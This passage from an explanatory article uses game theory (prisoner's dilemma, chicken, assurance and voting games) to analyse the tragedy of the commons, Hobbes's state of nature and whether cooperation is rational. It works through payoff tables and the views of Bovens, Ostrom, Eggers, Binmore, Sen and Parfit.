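The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mild prisoner's dilemma in which total abstention also wastes good grass. It is almost identical to Bovens's case in which barn feeding has exactly the same payoff as universal grazing, except that the dilemma requires a herdsman who stays away to benefit slightly from the good condition of a pasture he doesn't use. Without that benefit, universal cooperation would be no better than universal defection. The entry's description of the herdsmen mistakenly defines cooperation as letting one's cow graze and defection as keeping it off, but its graph and the rest of its discussion correctly treat users of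 the commons as defectors.

### Chicken, assurance and voting

Bovens compares four games with a table for three people. It gives the move that each person prefers, depending on what the other two do:

| Game | Both others cooperate | One other cooperates | Neither cooperates | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Defect | All defect |
| Assurance | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | All cooperate, or all defect |
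| Chicken | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Two defect and one cooperates |
| Voting | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Two cooperate and one defects, or all defect |

Each of the other games differs from the prisoner's dilemma by a single preference. In all four, people can end up worse off than they could have been by acting together, but for different reasons.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers steer straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. On a commons, the difficulty is deciding who holds back. In the example where barn feeding pays 15, everyone would rather be one of the seven who graze than one of the three who don't. If the herders can't agree on who grazes, each might choose at random. They are all content to do so only if each grazes with a probability of about 72 per cent. Each then earns an average of 15, the same as from barn feeding, so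 the pasture adds nothing to their income. A herder may also try to commit himself to grazing before the others decide, to give them a reason to stay away.

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each person prefers to cooperate if the others will and to defect if they won't. The name stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In Bovens's version for a commons, a field yields a large harvest if everyone works it, but each person could work a small garden plot instead. If people don't trust one another, they keep to their gardens, and the tragedy is that the field is neglected rather than overused.

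Hardin later described something similar in an encyclopedia article, where he imagined a commons full of angels and one "nonangel", who takes more than his share. When the angels realise they are losing out, some of them start grabbing too. People who give up restraint only when others do are closer to the hunters than to the prisoners, and some commentators read Hobbes's state of nature the same way.

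In the voting game, cooperating is worthwhile only when the outcome depends on it. Bovens cites an example that Hugh Ward adapted from the novel *Three Men in a Boat*. One man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, and two are enough to move it, so each wants to row only if exactly one of the others does. Clearing a drainage ditch shared by three owners could work the same way if it takes two of them. With only two owners, this becomes an assurance game, because neither can leave the work to someone else. Bovens uses this to explain why Hume expected two neighbours to drain their meadow and a thousand to fail.

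Bovens also finds a voting game in a sixteenth-century Indian story about the emperor Akbar and his adviser Birbar. A hundred wise men are each told to pour a bucket of milk into an empty well at night. Each brings water instead, and explains afterwards that nobody would notice one bucket of water among ninety-nine of milk. Bovens argues that this excuse fits a game in which enough contributions make one more unnecessary. He argues that it doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has a reason to expect the others to cooperate, or an assurance game, where expecting others to cooperate is a reason to do the same. His reading is plausible, but the excuse is weak evidence about the game, because people in a prisoner's dilemma can also be wrong about what others will do.

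### What each game implies for policy

In an assurance game, talking may be enough to get herders to cooperate. Once herders believe that the others will hold back, each wants to hold back too, so an authority mainly needs to spread reliable information. In a prisoner's dilemma, a herder who has promised to keep 12 animals still earns more with 20, whether or not the others keep their promises. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues stress that communication alone is not enough in this case, and conclude that the players need either a third party, such as a government, or repeated play with enough patience.

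The legal scholar Daniel Cole and the economist Peter Grossman argue in *Institutions Matter* (2008) that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for the herders' problem. They think the problem is more like an assurance game, in which defecting is not always the best move, because herders can communicate and cooperate, while the police keep the prisoners from doing either. But talk alone doesn't change the payoffs in the table of 12s and 20s. Cole and Grossman's argument works only if the herders use their talks to set up arrangements that change the payoffs, such as fines or shared guards, which somebody has to create and pay for.

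The five-herder table also supports Brennan and Brooks's point that the last cooperator needs a larger fine than the first. A herder gains 64 by keeping 20 animals instead of 12 when everyone else keeps 20, but 320 when everyone else keeps 12. A fine of 100 would therefore persuade only one herder to keep 12, and persuading all five would take a fine of more than 320.

When herders can choose any herd size, a tax of 48 per animal brings them to 12 each. The tax equals the loss each animal causes the other four herders, because it takes 1 off the value of each of the 48 animals they keep under the joint plan. But after paying the tax, a herder has 144 left, less than the 400 he earned on the overgrazed pasture. The herders gain only if they get much of the money back. A limit of 12 animals each avoids this problem, provided that someone can count the animals.

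In a game of Chicken, the group needs a way to choose who may use the commons, such as a lottery, a rota or a fixed number of permits. In a voting game, it has to name the people who will do the work, or divide the work into jobs small enough that everyone is needed.

According to Faysse's *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons* (2005), management rules may be valuable because they can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game whose best outcome is also an equilibrium. Ostrom warned against basing policy on the prisoner's dilemma as a metaphor, because it encourages policymakers to treat the rules of the game as fixed. Unlike the prisoners, who can't change what the district attorney offers them, people who share a pasture can sometimes change their own rules.

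### Open access and common property

Hardin's pasture is "open to all", but Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) argue in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* that common property is not. They define it as a resource that a group of owners have equal rights to use, and from which they can exclude everyone else. They reject the maxim that everybody's property is nobody's property, because common property never belonged to everybody. Fish on the high seas were a different case because they had no owners, although economists had called them common property for years.

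Village commons in Europe usually had both members and rules. The owners set the dates of the grazing season and allowed grazing only by day. Each owner needed enough feed of his own to support his animals at night and out of season, which limited the size of his herd. Where overgrazing was still a threat, the villagers set quotas, a practice the English called stinting. One quota was a horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop add that overgrazing did not cause the enclosure of the British commons, which they attribute partly to landlords who wanted to graze sheep for the wool trade.

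Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later*, distinguish a resource from the rules of ownership that apply to it. It is hard to keep people from using fish, forests and pastures, and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. People may still hold such resources in four ways: as open access, private property, communal property or state property. In their view, Hardin's conclusion that overuse is inevitable rests on treating communal property as open access.

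The grazing model illustrates this difference. Suppose that a herder can earn 4 by doing other work. Under open access, newcomers keep arriving until there are 59 herders, each earning 4, and the pasture leaves them no better off than if it didn't exist. If the five original herders can keep everyone else out, they earn 400 each, but they still overgraze. They could earn 720 each if they also limited their own herds. Faysse makes the general point that a group may know exactly who its members are and still fail to control what they take. Common property needs rules about both membership and use, and critics of Hardin who stress only the exclusion of outsiders overlook the need to limit use.

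Hardin accepted part of the criticism. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) he wrote that, to judge from his critics, his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people felt free to help themselves. A managed commons, he said, might work or fail depending on the details, but overuse made ruin inevitable on an unmanaged one.

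Even this narrower claim is too strong for a small group, since the five herders without limits lose 44 per cent of their possible income but still have a pasture. Hardin also described the managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise. A village that jointly owns its pasture and sets its own stints fits neither description well, and Ostrom's field studies include many groups that govern themselves this way.

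## Is Hobbes's state of nature a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether Hobbes's state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what people want, whereas for a shared pasture it depends on the herd sizes its users can choose. If everyone would gain by attacking a neighbour who means no harm, attacking is dominant and the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma. If some people would rather leave such a neighbour in peace, it is not a prisoner's dilemma, and something other than the gains from attacking must explain why those people fight.

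Rawls, and Gauthier in his 1969 book, took the state of nature to be a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, one that the players face only once. This reading suits Hobbes's aim of proving, much as a geometer proves a theorem, that people without a government will be at war, because dominance gives a very short proof. But the proof works only if everyone has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and chapter 13 of *Leviathan* suggests that Hobbes didn't think everyone does.

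### Moderates and dominators

The evidence is Hobbes's description of the moderates, who attack only in order to survive. They like peace better than conquest, while the dominators have the opposite preference:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominator** | Attacking a peaceful neighbour | Peace | War | Staying peaceful while the neighbour attacks |
| **Moderate** | Peace | Attacking a peaceful neighbour | War | Staying peaceful while the neighbour attacks |

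Only the dominator ranks the outcomes like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. The moderate has the preferences of a player in an assurance game.

Fear also plays no part in the decision to attack in a prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn point out that a player for whom attacking is dominant will attack even when he is certain that his neighbour is peaceful. For Hobbes, however, diffidence, or fearful distrust of others, makes anticipation reasonable.

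Hobbes moves from equal ability to competition, from competition to diffidence, and from diffidence to anticipation, which is "no more than his own conservation requireth". He mentions people who take pleasure in conquest (dominators) only after this, in a sentence that begins "Also because there be some". Eggers concludes from this that dominators are an additional reason for war rather than its foundation, as do Schaefer and Sohn. But Eggers notes that Hobbes replaced "Also" with "Quoniam" ("since") in the Latin edition of 1668, which makes the dominators sound like the only reason. Eggers still prefers the English version, because Hobbes also says in the Latin one that people fight over goods merely to preserve themselves, which doesn't fit the new wording.

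Other passages support this conclusion, which would otherwise rest on a single adverb. In chapter 11 Hobbes attributes to all mankind a restless desire for power that ends only in death, but those who have this desire need not be dominators. He explains that a man may be content with moderate power and still seek more, because he cannot otherwise secure what he has. Hobbes's second law of nature requires a man to be willing to lay down his right when others are willing to lay down theirs. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to lay down his right even then.

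Gauthier later changed his description of the state of nature. In 1988 he wrote that it "is not a true prisoner's dilemma" but appears to be one, because people's passions undermine agreements that would otherwise be rational (quoted in Piirimäe 2006, *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*).

### If people meet more than once

The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton kept the prisoner's dilemma but assumed that people play it repeatedly. This is more realistic, since neighbours meet again and can remember what happened last time. It also makes striking first look less safe. Moehler reports Kavka's argument that someone who always attacks exposes herself to her victims' violence and marks herself as especially dangerous, so others should eliminate her first.

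Modelling the state of nature as a repeated prisoner's dilemma can make its war hard to explain. If the players know when the game will end, they have the same reason to defect as in a single round. If it has no fixed end and they care enough about the future, cooperating can be rational, but so can many other ways of playing, including constant war. Hampton explained the war by arguing that some people are too short-sighted to see that they are in a repeated game. Schaefer and Sohn object that this blames the war on fools, whereas Hobbes thought that sensible people would attack. Moehler agrees that some people may misjudge their situation, but argues that far-sighted people would also hold back from cooperating because they can't be sure that others will.

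Eggers doubts that reputation could protect anyone. A man who stays peaceful to earn a good reputation may be killed or enslaved before it helps him. If he survives, it will help only if he meets the same people again, or if strangers have heard of him and recognise him. Hampton suggested that a cooperator could teach others the value of cooperating, but Piirimäe notes that Hampton thought this plausible only where the risks are small. One of Hampton's examples is trading a horse for a cow, whereas people in Hobbes's state of nature must decide whether to disarm, which is a greater risk.

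These objections are strong for strangers in a large population but weaker for neighbours. Hobbes himself expects people to form confederacies, which requires some knowledge of whom to trust. He relies on that knowledge in his reply to the "Foole", who breaks agreements whenever he benefits from it. So the repeated game describes part of Hobbes's world well, but it doesn't show why all of it should be at war.

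### The assurance game

Moehler argues that the state of nature is an assurance game. His evidence is that Hobbes separates the second law of nature from the third, which tells people to keep their agreements. On Moehler's reading, the problem in the state of nature is assuring people that others will also give up their rights. The temptation to break agreements becomes a problem only after people have set up a society.

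A worked example makes clear how much assurance a moderate needs. Suppose he gets 4 from mutual peace, 3 from attacking a peaceful neighbour, 2 from mutual attack and 0 from staying peaceful while the neighbour attacks. Let q be the chance that the neighbour attacks. Then:

- Staying peaceful gives him 4(1 - q) on average, which is 4 - 4q.
- Attacking gives him 3(1 - q) + 2q, which is 3 - q.

Staying peaceful is better when 4 - 4q is greater than 3 - q, which means q is less than 1/3. Moehler's payoffs of 4, 3, 0 and -2, in the same order, give the same limit.

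Now suppose that an attack on an unprepared person usually kills him, and change the payoff of 0 to -16. Staying peaceful then gives 4 - 20q on average, which is better than attacking only if q is less than 1/19, or about 5 per cent. The man still likes mutual peace best, but he must now be about 95 per cent sure that his neighbour will stay peaceful before he does the same.

The main objection to modelling the state of nature as an assurance game is that mutual peace is also an equilibrium, so the game doesn't prove that war must follow. Schaefer and Sohn add that real people could talk, signal their intentions or disarm in turn, and that in experiments on such games, communication usually leads players to the better equilibrium. They also object that Moehler excludes aggressive people from the state of nature proper, although Hobbes plainly includes them.

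Eggers tries to preserve the prediction of war by assuming that people follow a maximin rule, choosing the move whose worst result is least bad. Attacking gives the moderate at least 2, while staying peaceful may give him 0 or -16, so he attacks. But the rule ignores how likely the worst result is, so someone who followed it would attack even if the chance of trouble were one in a million. Hobbes's own example suggests a less extreme caution, since his traveller arms himself but still makes the journey.

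The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström also think that the assurance game captures Hobbes's state of nature, because the conflict there comes from a lack of trust. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* they suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may be popular because its single equilibrium makes it convenient. They describe it as an extreme case of the assurance game or of chicken, in which hostility has grown so strong that war is the dominant strategy. They are less hopeful than Schaefer and Sohn about what talking can do. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power.

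### Submission and glory

Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna read the state of nature as a game of chicken. Each person would like to dominate the other, but because violent death is the worst of evils, each would rather submit than fight. This reading would explain why some groups without a government settle into a peaceful order of strong and weak. Patrick Neal took the fear of death further, arguing that attacking, being attacked and fighting all lead to death in the long run, so people should regard them as equally bad. With those preferences, cooperating is never worse than attacking and is sometimes better, so there would be no war.

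Both readings conflict with Hobbes's claim that anticipation is reasonable. If people preferred submission to war, a man who knew an attack was coming would do better to give in than to strike first. Eggers adds that submission in Hobbes normally follows a lost fight, and that the victim may die before he can submit. Piirimäe argues that submission isn't safe either, because a master may force his subjects to take greater risks in his defence than they would have taken for themselves. He also cites Hobbes's remark in chapter 15 that most men would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged.

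Piirimäe builds his own model on this concern for honour. People start with the preferences of an assurance game, but they also care about how far they are ahead of others. He gives the desire for superiority a weight between 0 and 1, and the formula comes down to a person's own payoff minus that weight times the other person's payoff. Applied with a weight of 1/2 to the moderate who gets 4, 3, 2 or 0, it has these results:

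| Outcome | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Payoff including glory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a peaceful neighbour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mutual peace | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mutual attack | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Staying peaceful while the neighbour attacks | 0 | 3 | -1.5 |

The outcomes are now ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, any weight above 1/4 is enough to produce this ranking. The thresholds in Piirimäe's two examples are 1/3 and 1/7.

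Piirimäe concedes that such numbers are conjectural. His formula also compares payoffs between people, which standard game theory does not allow. Eggers replies that glory plays no part in Hobbes's case for anticipation. Piirimäe is right that Hobbes attributes glory to everyone, not just to dominators, since "every man looketh that his companion should value him". But Hobbes mostly describes people who resent contempt, which doesn't mean they enjoy a neighbour's losses. A man who minds only when others look down on him gains nothing by attacking a neighbour who respects him.

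### When a moderate meets a dominator

The assurance dilemma combines the two rankings. Kavka described it in an unpublished manuscript of 1989, and other commentators have adopted it since. If the moderate keeps the payoffs of the worked example, and the dominator gets 4 for attacking a peaceful neighbour and 3 for mutual peace, the game looks like this, with the moderate's payoff first:

| | Dominator stays peaceful | Dominator attacks |
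|---|---|---|
| **Moderate stays peaceful** | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Moderate attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance dilemma, a moderate faces a dominator, who does better by attacking whatever the moderate does. The moderate knows this and attacks too, since war gives the moderate 2 and staying peaceful under attack gives 0. War is therefore the only equilibrium. It gives each player 2, although peace would have given the moderate 4 and the dominator 3. This game fits Hobbes's text better than any game in which both players rank the outcomes the same way.

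It covers only one kind of meeting, however. Eggers points out that two dominators face a prisoner's dilemma and two moderates an assurance game, so describing anticipation requires all three games. If people could tell whom they were facing, two moderates could live in peace, and a moderate facing a dominator would attack from simple prudence, without diffidence. Hobbes's moderates are afraid because they can't tell which kind of person they are facing, and a table in which both players know each other's preferences leaves out that uncertainty.

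### Fights over vital goods

Eggers thinks that all three games also leave out the source of the fear. When two people want something that neither needs to live, a moderate will give it up rather than fight. But suppose two people in a drought find only enough water for one. Each will die if he gives it up and has some chance of living if he fights. So both fight, however modest they are, and exactly one survives.

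When two people must fight over food or water to survive, they are in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This is not a collective action problem, because both would die if they both held back. Eggers thinks such fights matter because they make everyone else afraid. People who know that they may one day have to fight to survive try to collect as much food and water as they can beforehand, so they attack even neighbours who seem peaceful. Because people at war do not farm, food becomes scarcer and further fights become more likely.

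Eggers admits that Hobbes never says in this argument that goods are scarce, but answers that occasional or local shortages are enough. Piirimäe thinks there may be enough for everyone to live on, and that people compete because each wants more power than the others in order to keep what he has. Hobbes's text allows both explanations. He says that people fight "principally" for their own preservation, which favours Eggers, but he also describes a general desire for power in chapter 11. The more serious limit of the zero-sum game is that it explains only the fights in which survival is at stake. To explain a war of everyone against everyone, Eggers still needs the fear that the assurance game describes.

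### How uncertainty spreads war

Several more recent models assume that people don't know one another's preferences. Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, uses a Bayesian game in which each player is either a moderate or a dominator, knows their own type and assigns probabilities to the types of the others. Chung shows that everyone may attack even when most people strictly prefer peace.

Suppose, in the worked example, that every moderate gets -16 for staying peaceful when the neighbour attacks, and that dominators make up 6 per cent of the population. Each moderate then has at least a 6 per cent chance of meeting an attacker, which is above the 1/19 threshold for attacking to be better. Every moderate therefore does better to attack even if all the other moderates stay peaceful, so universal war is the only equilibrium. If the payoff were 0 instead of -16, this would happen only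 if dominators made up more than a third of the population. Similarly, Chung's general result is that war is inevitable if there are enough dominators or if people value their lives highly enough.

Schaefer and Sohn object, first, that Hobbes distinguishes modest from vainglorious men in his earlier book *De Cive* but does not say in *Leviathan* that there are exactly two types. Second, they argue that Chung gets war from an arbitrarily small number of dominators only by letting the value of life grow without limit, so that nobody would take even a slight risk to help someone else. They also cite a passage in which Hobbes allows that great pain can make people count death as a good. The second objection affects only the claim about arbitrarily small numbers, because 6 dominators in 100 can start a war with a finite loss of -16.

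Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, drops the assumption that people reason out the whole game in advance, because he thinks individuals in anarchy could not plausibly know enough about one another to do this. In his computer simulations, people change their behaviour as they learn from repeated meetings, and each moderate may have a different limit beyond which he starts to attack. Even when only a small percentage are dominators, the others are liable to copy their conduct until everyone is at war.

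A simplified version with 100 people shows how this can happen. Five are dominators, who always attack, and the other 95 are moderates with different limits:

| People | They attack once the share of attackers reaches | Attackers after they join |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (always) | 5 |
| 10 | 5 per cent | 15 |
| 20 | 15 per cent | 35 |
| 30 | 35 per cent | 65 |
| 35 | 65 per cent | 100 |

The last 35 people would stay peaceful even if more than half of the population were attacking, so the five dominators alone could not have provoked them. Of the 65 attackers who do provoke them, 60 are themselves moderates. The moderates' limits can differ even if all of them are equally aggressive. If everyone gets 4 for mutual peace, 3 for attacking a peaceful neighbour and 2 for mutual attack, the limits correspond to payoffs of about -17, -3.7, 0.1 and 1.5 for staying peaceful while the neighbour attacks.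 The first moderates to attack are those who have the most to fear from being attacked while peaceful.

Small changes can stop the spread. With four dominators instead of five, nobody else reaches his limit, and 96 people remain at peace. If the group of 20 had a limit of 16 per cent instead of 15, the war would stop at 15 attackers. Schaefer and Sohn read Vanderschraaf as showing that any proportion of dominators, however small, is enough to cause war. Vanderschraaf himself reports only that the population may settle into either peace or war, depending on the initial conditions.

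Vanderschraaf developed the comparison with tipping points in *Game theory meets threshold analysis*. Anarchy and revolution pose problems with much the same structure, yet game theorists usually conclude that anarchy must end in war, while people who study tipping points conclude that a revolution can succeed. Vanderschraaf argues that the two methods are compatible and combines them in one model. In a revolution, each person joins once enough others have, and most of them may want the result.

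### Trust that unravels in the mind

Schaefer and Sohn wanted a proof instead of a simulation. They start with quantities of goods rather than preferences. Two people who cooperate get 2 units each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Anyone who cares only about his own share faces a prisoner's dilemma. But modest people dislike inequality, so Schaefer and Sohn multiply the difference between the two shares by a "modesty" weight, a, and subtract the result from each person's share. A lone defector's payoff is then 3 - 3a, so he would prefer mutual cooperation, which is worth 2 to him, if a is more than 1/3.

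Nobody can see how modest anyone else is. The payoffs imply that a person with weight a will cooperate only if the probability that the other cooperates is at least (1 + 3a)/(6a). This threshold is 1 for a weight of 1/3, 5/6 for a weight of 1/2, and 2/3 for a weight of 1.

In one of their examples, the weights are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. The reasoning then runs as follows:

- One sixth of the population has a weight below 1/3 and will defect whatever the others do, so at most five sixths can cooperate.
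- People with weights below 1/2 need more than five sixths to cooperate, so they defect as well. This leaves five eighths.
- Even the most modest person needs two thirds, which is more than five eighths, so nobody cooperates.

(Schaefer and Sohn reverse one step, writing that people with thresholds below five sixths defect, when it should be those with thresholds above.) This can happen without anyone meeting an attacker, as long as each person knows how modesty is distributed and that everyone else can follow the same reasoning. That is a lot to know in a world without shared institutions, and Vanderschraaf had already criticised this kind of assumption.

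Schaefer and Sohn prove that if the weights are spread evenly up to a maximum of 1, any proportion of people who always defect, however small, destroys cooperation completely. The result depends on that maximum. If the weights ran from 0.2 to 2, about 7 per cent of people would always defect, but the reasoning would stop with five sixths of the population still cooperating. Schaefer and Sohn accept such exceptions and say that their conclusion requires a population that is not too altruistic.

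### Does war need dominators?

Schaefer and Sohn define a dominator as someone who enjoys having more than others, and their example contains none. The first people to defect are mildly modest, but not modest enough to give up the extra unit, so war doesn't require dominators in this sense. But Chung and Vanderschraaf call anyone who would attack a peaceful neighbour a dominator, and by that definition one sixth of the population in the example are dominators from the start. Schaefer and Sohn admit that none of the models of uncertainty produces inevitable war without some dominators in this second sense. Vanderschraaf's simulations are a partial exception, because moderates who often attack by accident can start a war on their own.

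A population of only moderates can still be at war. In the 100-person example, if all 100 are already attacking, every moderate's limit has been passed, so replacing the five dominators with moderates would not bring peace. A war can therefore continue without dominators, but something has to start it. Eggers's fights over vital goods could do this, since even moderates take part in them, though the models of uncertainty do not include such fights.

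Hobbes's evidence from everyday life fits a mixed population well. A man who locks his doors at night need not think that all his neighbours are thieves, because a few thieves he can't identify are reason enough. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows how war can be stable although everyone would prefer peace, but it describes only the dominators' motives correctly. Dominators are tempted to attack even a neighbour who they know will keep the peace, whereas moderates attack out of fear and would have no reason to attack such a neighbour.

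## Does the argument for defecting show that cooperating is irrational?

Hobbes's dominators face a true prisoner's dilemma, and so do herders whose only options are to keep 12 animals or 20. Defecting is dominant for each of them, so it seems a rational person in that position must defect. How much this proves depends on whether the payoffs measure one thing a player wants, such as money, safety or a short prison sentence, or everything he cares about.

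### If the payoffs include everything

In *Why all the fuss?*, the economist Ken Binmore (2015) argues that the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma is trivial, and that the puzzle is why some scholars need to deny the obvious. When he was a child, his mother would ask what would happen if everybody behaved as he did. He silently objected that it would be bad if everybody misbehaved, but he was only one person, and the question was beside the point if his conduct didn't affect anyone else's. He thinks Immanuel Kant made the same mistake as his mother with the categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

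Binmore's main argument is about where payoffs come from. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen quotes several versions of it in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011). To fill in Row's payoffs, Binmore asks what Row would do if he knew that Column was going to cooperate. If Row would defect, Binmore makes T larger than R. If Row would also defect knowing that Column was going to defect, Binmore makes P larger than S. Since Row would defect in both cases, if he is consistent he will also defect when he doesn't know what Column will do. On this account, defecting has the higher payoff because Row would defect, so it is nonsense to say that he defects because of the payoff. If he cooperates, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

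Lehtinen agrees that a player who has these payoffs will defect, but disagrees that the player's choices define those payoffs. Players choose between moves, not outcomes. Neither of Binmore's two questions reveals that Row prefers joint cooperation (R) to joint defection (P), because Row never chooses between those two outcomes. Lehtinen therefore treats payoffs as a description of preferences that players already have.

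His objection is sound, but it doesn't defeat the case for defecting. If the numbers already reflect a player's loyalty, guilt and sense of fairness as well as his prison sentence, then cooperating gets him an outcome he likes less than defecting would, whatever the other player does. Cooperating is then hard to call rational, though it isn't quite a contradiction, since he may have misread the table or lost his nerve. But nobody can tell from a list of prison sentences whether two robbers are in such a game, because a robber may prefer a year in prison to going free while his partner serves ten.

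The payoffs must also include later consequences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit points out that a true dilemma requires that neither player's choice affect the other's, now or later. He thinks such cases are rare between two people "outside prisons, or the offices of game-theorists", but normal among thousands, because one person's act is unlikely to change what most of the others do. Parfit therefore values the two-person game mainly as a model of larger ones.

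### If the payoffs record only money

When the payoffs are sums of money, the dominance argument shows how a player can get the most money. It settles what to do only for people who care about nothing but their own money. If each player also cares about the other's money, we can add to each player's payoff the other's payoff multiplied by a weight, w, which is 0 for someone indifferent to the other and 1 for someone who cares about both equally. Piirimäe's formula for glory instead subtracts the other person's payoff.

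| Outcome for a player | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting alone (T) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Joint cooperation (R) | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Joint defection (P) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cooperating alone (S) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

With a weight of 1/2 the game becomes chicken, because S is now more than P while T is still more than R. With a weight of 1, cooperating is the dominant move. The limits are easy to find:

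- Against a defector, cooperating gives 5w and defecting gives 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is more than 1/4.
- Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + 3w and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is better if w is more than 2/3.

Between 1/4 and 2/3, the players are in a game of chicken. In the equilibria where only one player cooperates, the two still earn less money in total than they would if both cooperated.

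With other payoffs, such as T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a weight of 1/2 on the other player's payoff produces an assurance game. Each player then values joint cooperation at 4.5, defecting alone at 4, joint defection at 3 and cooperating alone at 2. Two people who care about each other could still both defect out of distrust. Partial concern works better on the pasture with five herders. If each herder gives every other herder's income a weight of 1/2, each keeps 15 animals and earns 675, compared with 400 without that concern and 720 under the joint plan.

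Concern for others can lead people to contribute even in a large group, where one person's act barely affects anyone else. In the public goods game with a hundred players and a doubled pot, a gift of 10 costs the giver 9.80 and brings each of the 99 others only 0.20. Together, though, the others gain 19.80, so a player who gives each of them a weight of 1/2 will contribute. In the four-player game, any weight above 1/3 is enough. Parfit argues that people often mistakenly ignore effects that are trivial for each person affected. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might save himself some time but delay a thousand others by two seconds each, a total of more than half an hour.

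Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that people have some concern for others but thinks it is modest. Most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but very few regularly make large ones. He also warns that a theorist who adds enough factors to a model can make any consistent behaviour look like the pursuit of some goal. A weight on others' welfare chosen to fit what somebody has just done explains little unless it also predicts what that person will do in a new situation. The warning also applies to Binmore's own argument, because if a theorist rewrites the payoffs whenever a player cooperates, no observation can count against the claim that rational players defect.

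### Commitment

The economist Amartya Sen thinks that people sometimes cooperate for reasons that can't be represented by giving weight to other people's payoffs. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who acts because the thought of other people being tortured makes him sick is acting from sympathy, since their suffering makes him worse off. Someone who isn't made worse off by their suffering, but thinks torture is wrong and makes some sacrifice to try to stop it, is acting from commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen describing choice as a compromise among considerations "of which personal welfare may be just one".

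In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second boy then asks why he is complaining, since he has the small apple. If the first boy would have taken the small apple from sympathy, he should be pleased that his friend has the large one. His anger suggests to Sen that he would have taken the small one from commitment, even though this would leave him worse off. Peacock, in the *Introduction* to a book on Sen's essay, finds that this example leaves much unclear. The boy might, for instance, resent bad manners.

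Peacock (2019) observes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that commitment threatens the orthodox theory of choice more than sympathy does. Sympathy can go into the payoffs as a weight, but commitment separates what a person chooses from what is better for him. According to Lehtinen, Binmore answers that both belong in the payoffs, which the theorist should settle before analysing the game.

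This answer preserves the proof that a rational player defects, but the payoffs no longer show who is better off. Suppose a herder keeps 12 animals because he gave his word, when 20 would have earned him 320 more. If his payoffs are defined by his choice, he prefers keeping 12 and seems to have given up nothing. Parfit makes a similar complaint about economists who say that everyone by definition maximises his utility. Their claim cannot be false, but it is not about anyone's long-term self-interest.

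An older reply to the selfish player is that he misunderstands his own interests. Socrates argues in Plato's *Republic* that justice is a harmony in the soul and so part of a person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a possible solution to the free rider problem, because it would mean that acting unjustly is never in a person's interest. Parfit allows that acting morally may be one of the things that make a life go better, but replies that it could also deprive someone of too many of the others.

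Sen applied the idea of commitment to the prisoner's dilemma in his work on the assurance game. Suppose two robbers would each prefer to confess whatever the other did, but each follows a rule of staying silent if he expects his partner to stay silent. They act as if they were in an assurance game. If they trust each other, each gets 3 instead of 1, so they do better even by the preferences they are not acting on. A moral code that taught people to behave this way could therefore benefit everyone.

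Sen's argument shows that a cooperator need not be confused about his situation. It doesn't show that following the rule is in each robber's own interest, since a robber who broke the rule while his partner followed it would get 5. Sen did not need to show this. He saw little point in debating the "proper" definition of rationality, and objected to the assumption that people pursue their own interests in every act.

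### Parents who help their own children

People can be wholly unselfish and still face the same problem. Parfit describes two parents, strangers who cannot communicate, each with four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, each is left with one child, and if both save the other's, each is left with three. If one parent saves his own child and the other saves that child's three siblings, the first keeps all four of his children and the second loses all of his.

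The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, as when Bill and Rose exchange caps. Saving one's own child is dominant, but when both parents do so, two children live instead of six. Both limits on w are 1/3, so a parent would save the other's children only if he cared more than a third as much about each of them as about his own.

Parfit finds the same structure wherever people have special duties to different people. Fishermen who overfish to feed their children leave all the children hungrier. If the two prisoners' lawyers made the choice and each put his own client first, both clients would serve longer sentences. Governments that prioritize their own citizens can make the citizens of every country worse off.

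Parfit notes that even pure altruists, who give no weight to their own interests, can face a similar dilemma. Suppose two of them each own a pair of glasses worth 3 to its owner and 1 to the other. Whatever the other does, each does more for the other by giving the glasses away. But if both do so, each has glasses worth 1 instead of 3, so each has failed by his own standard, the other's good.

### Theories that defeat themselves

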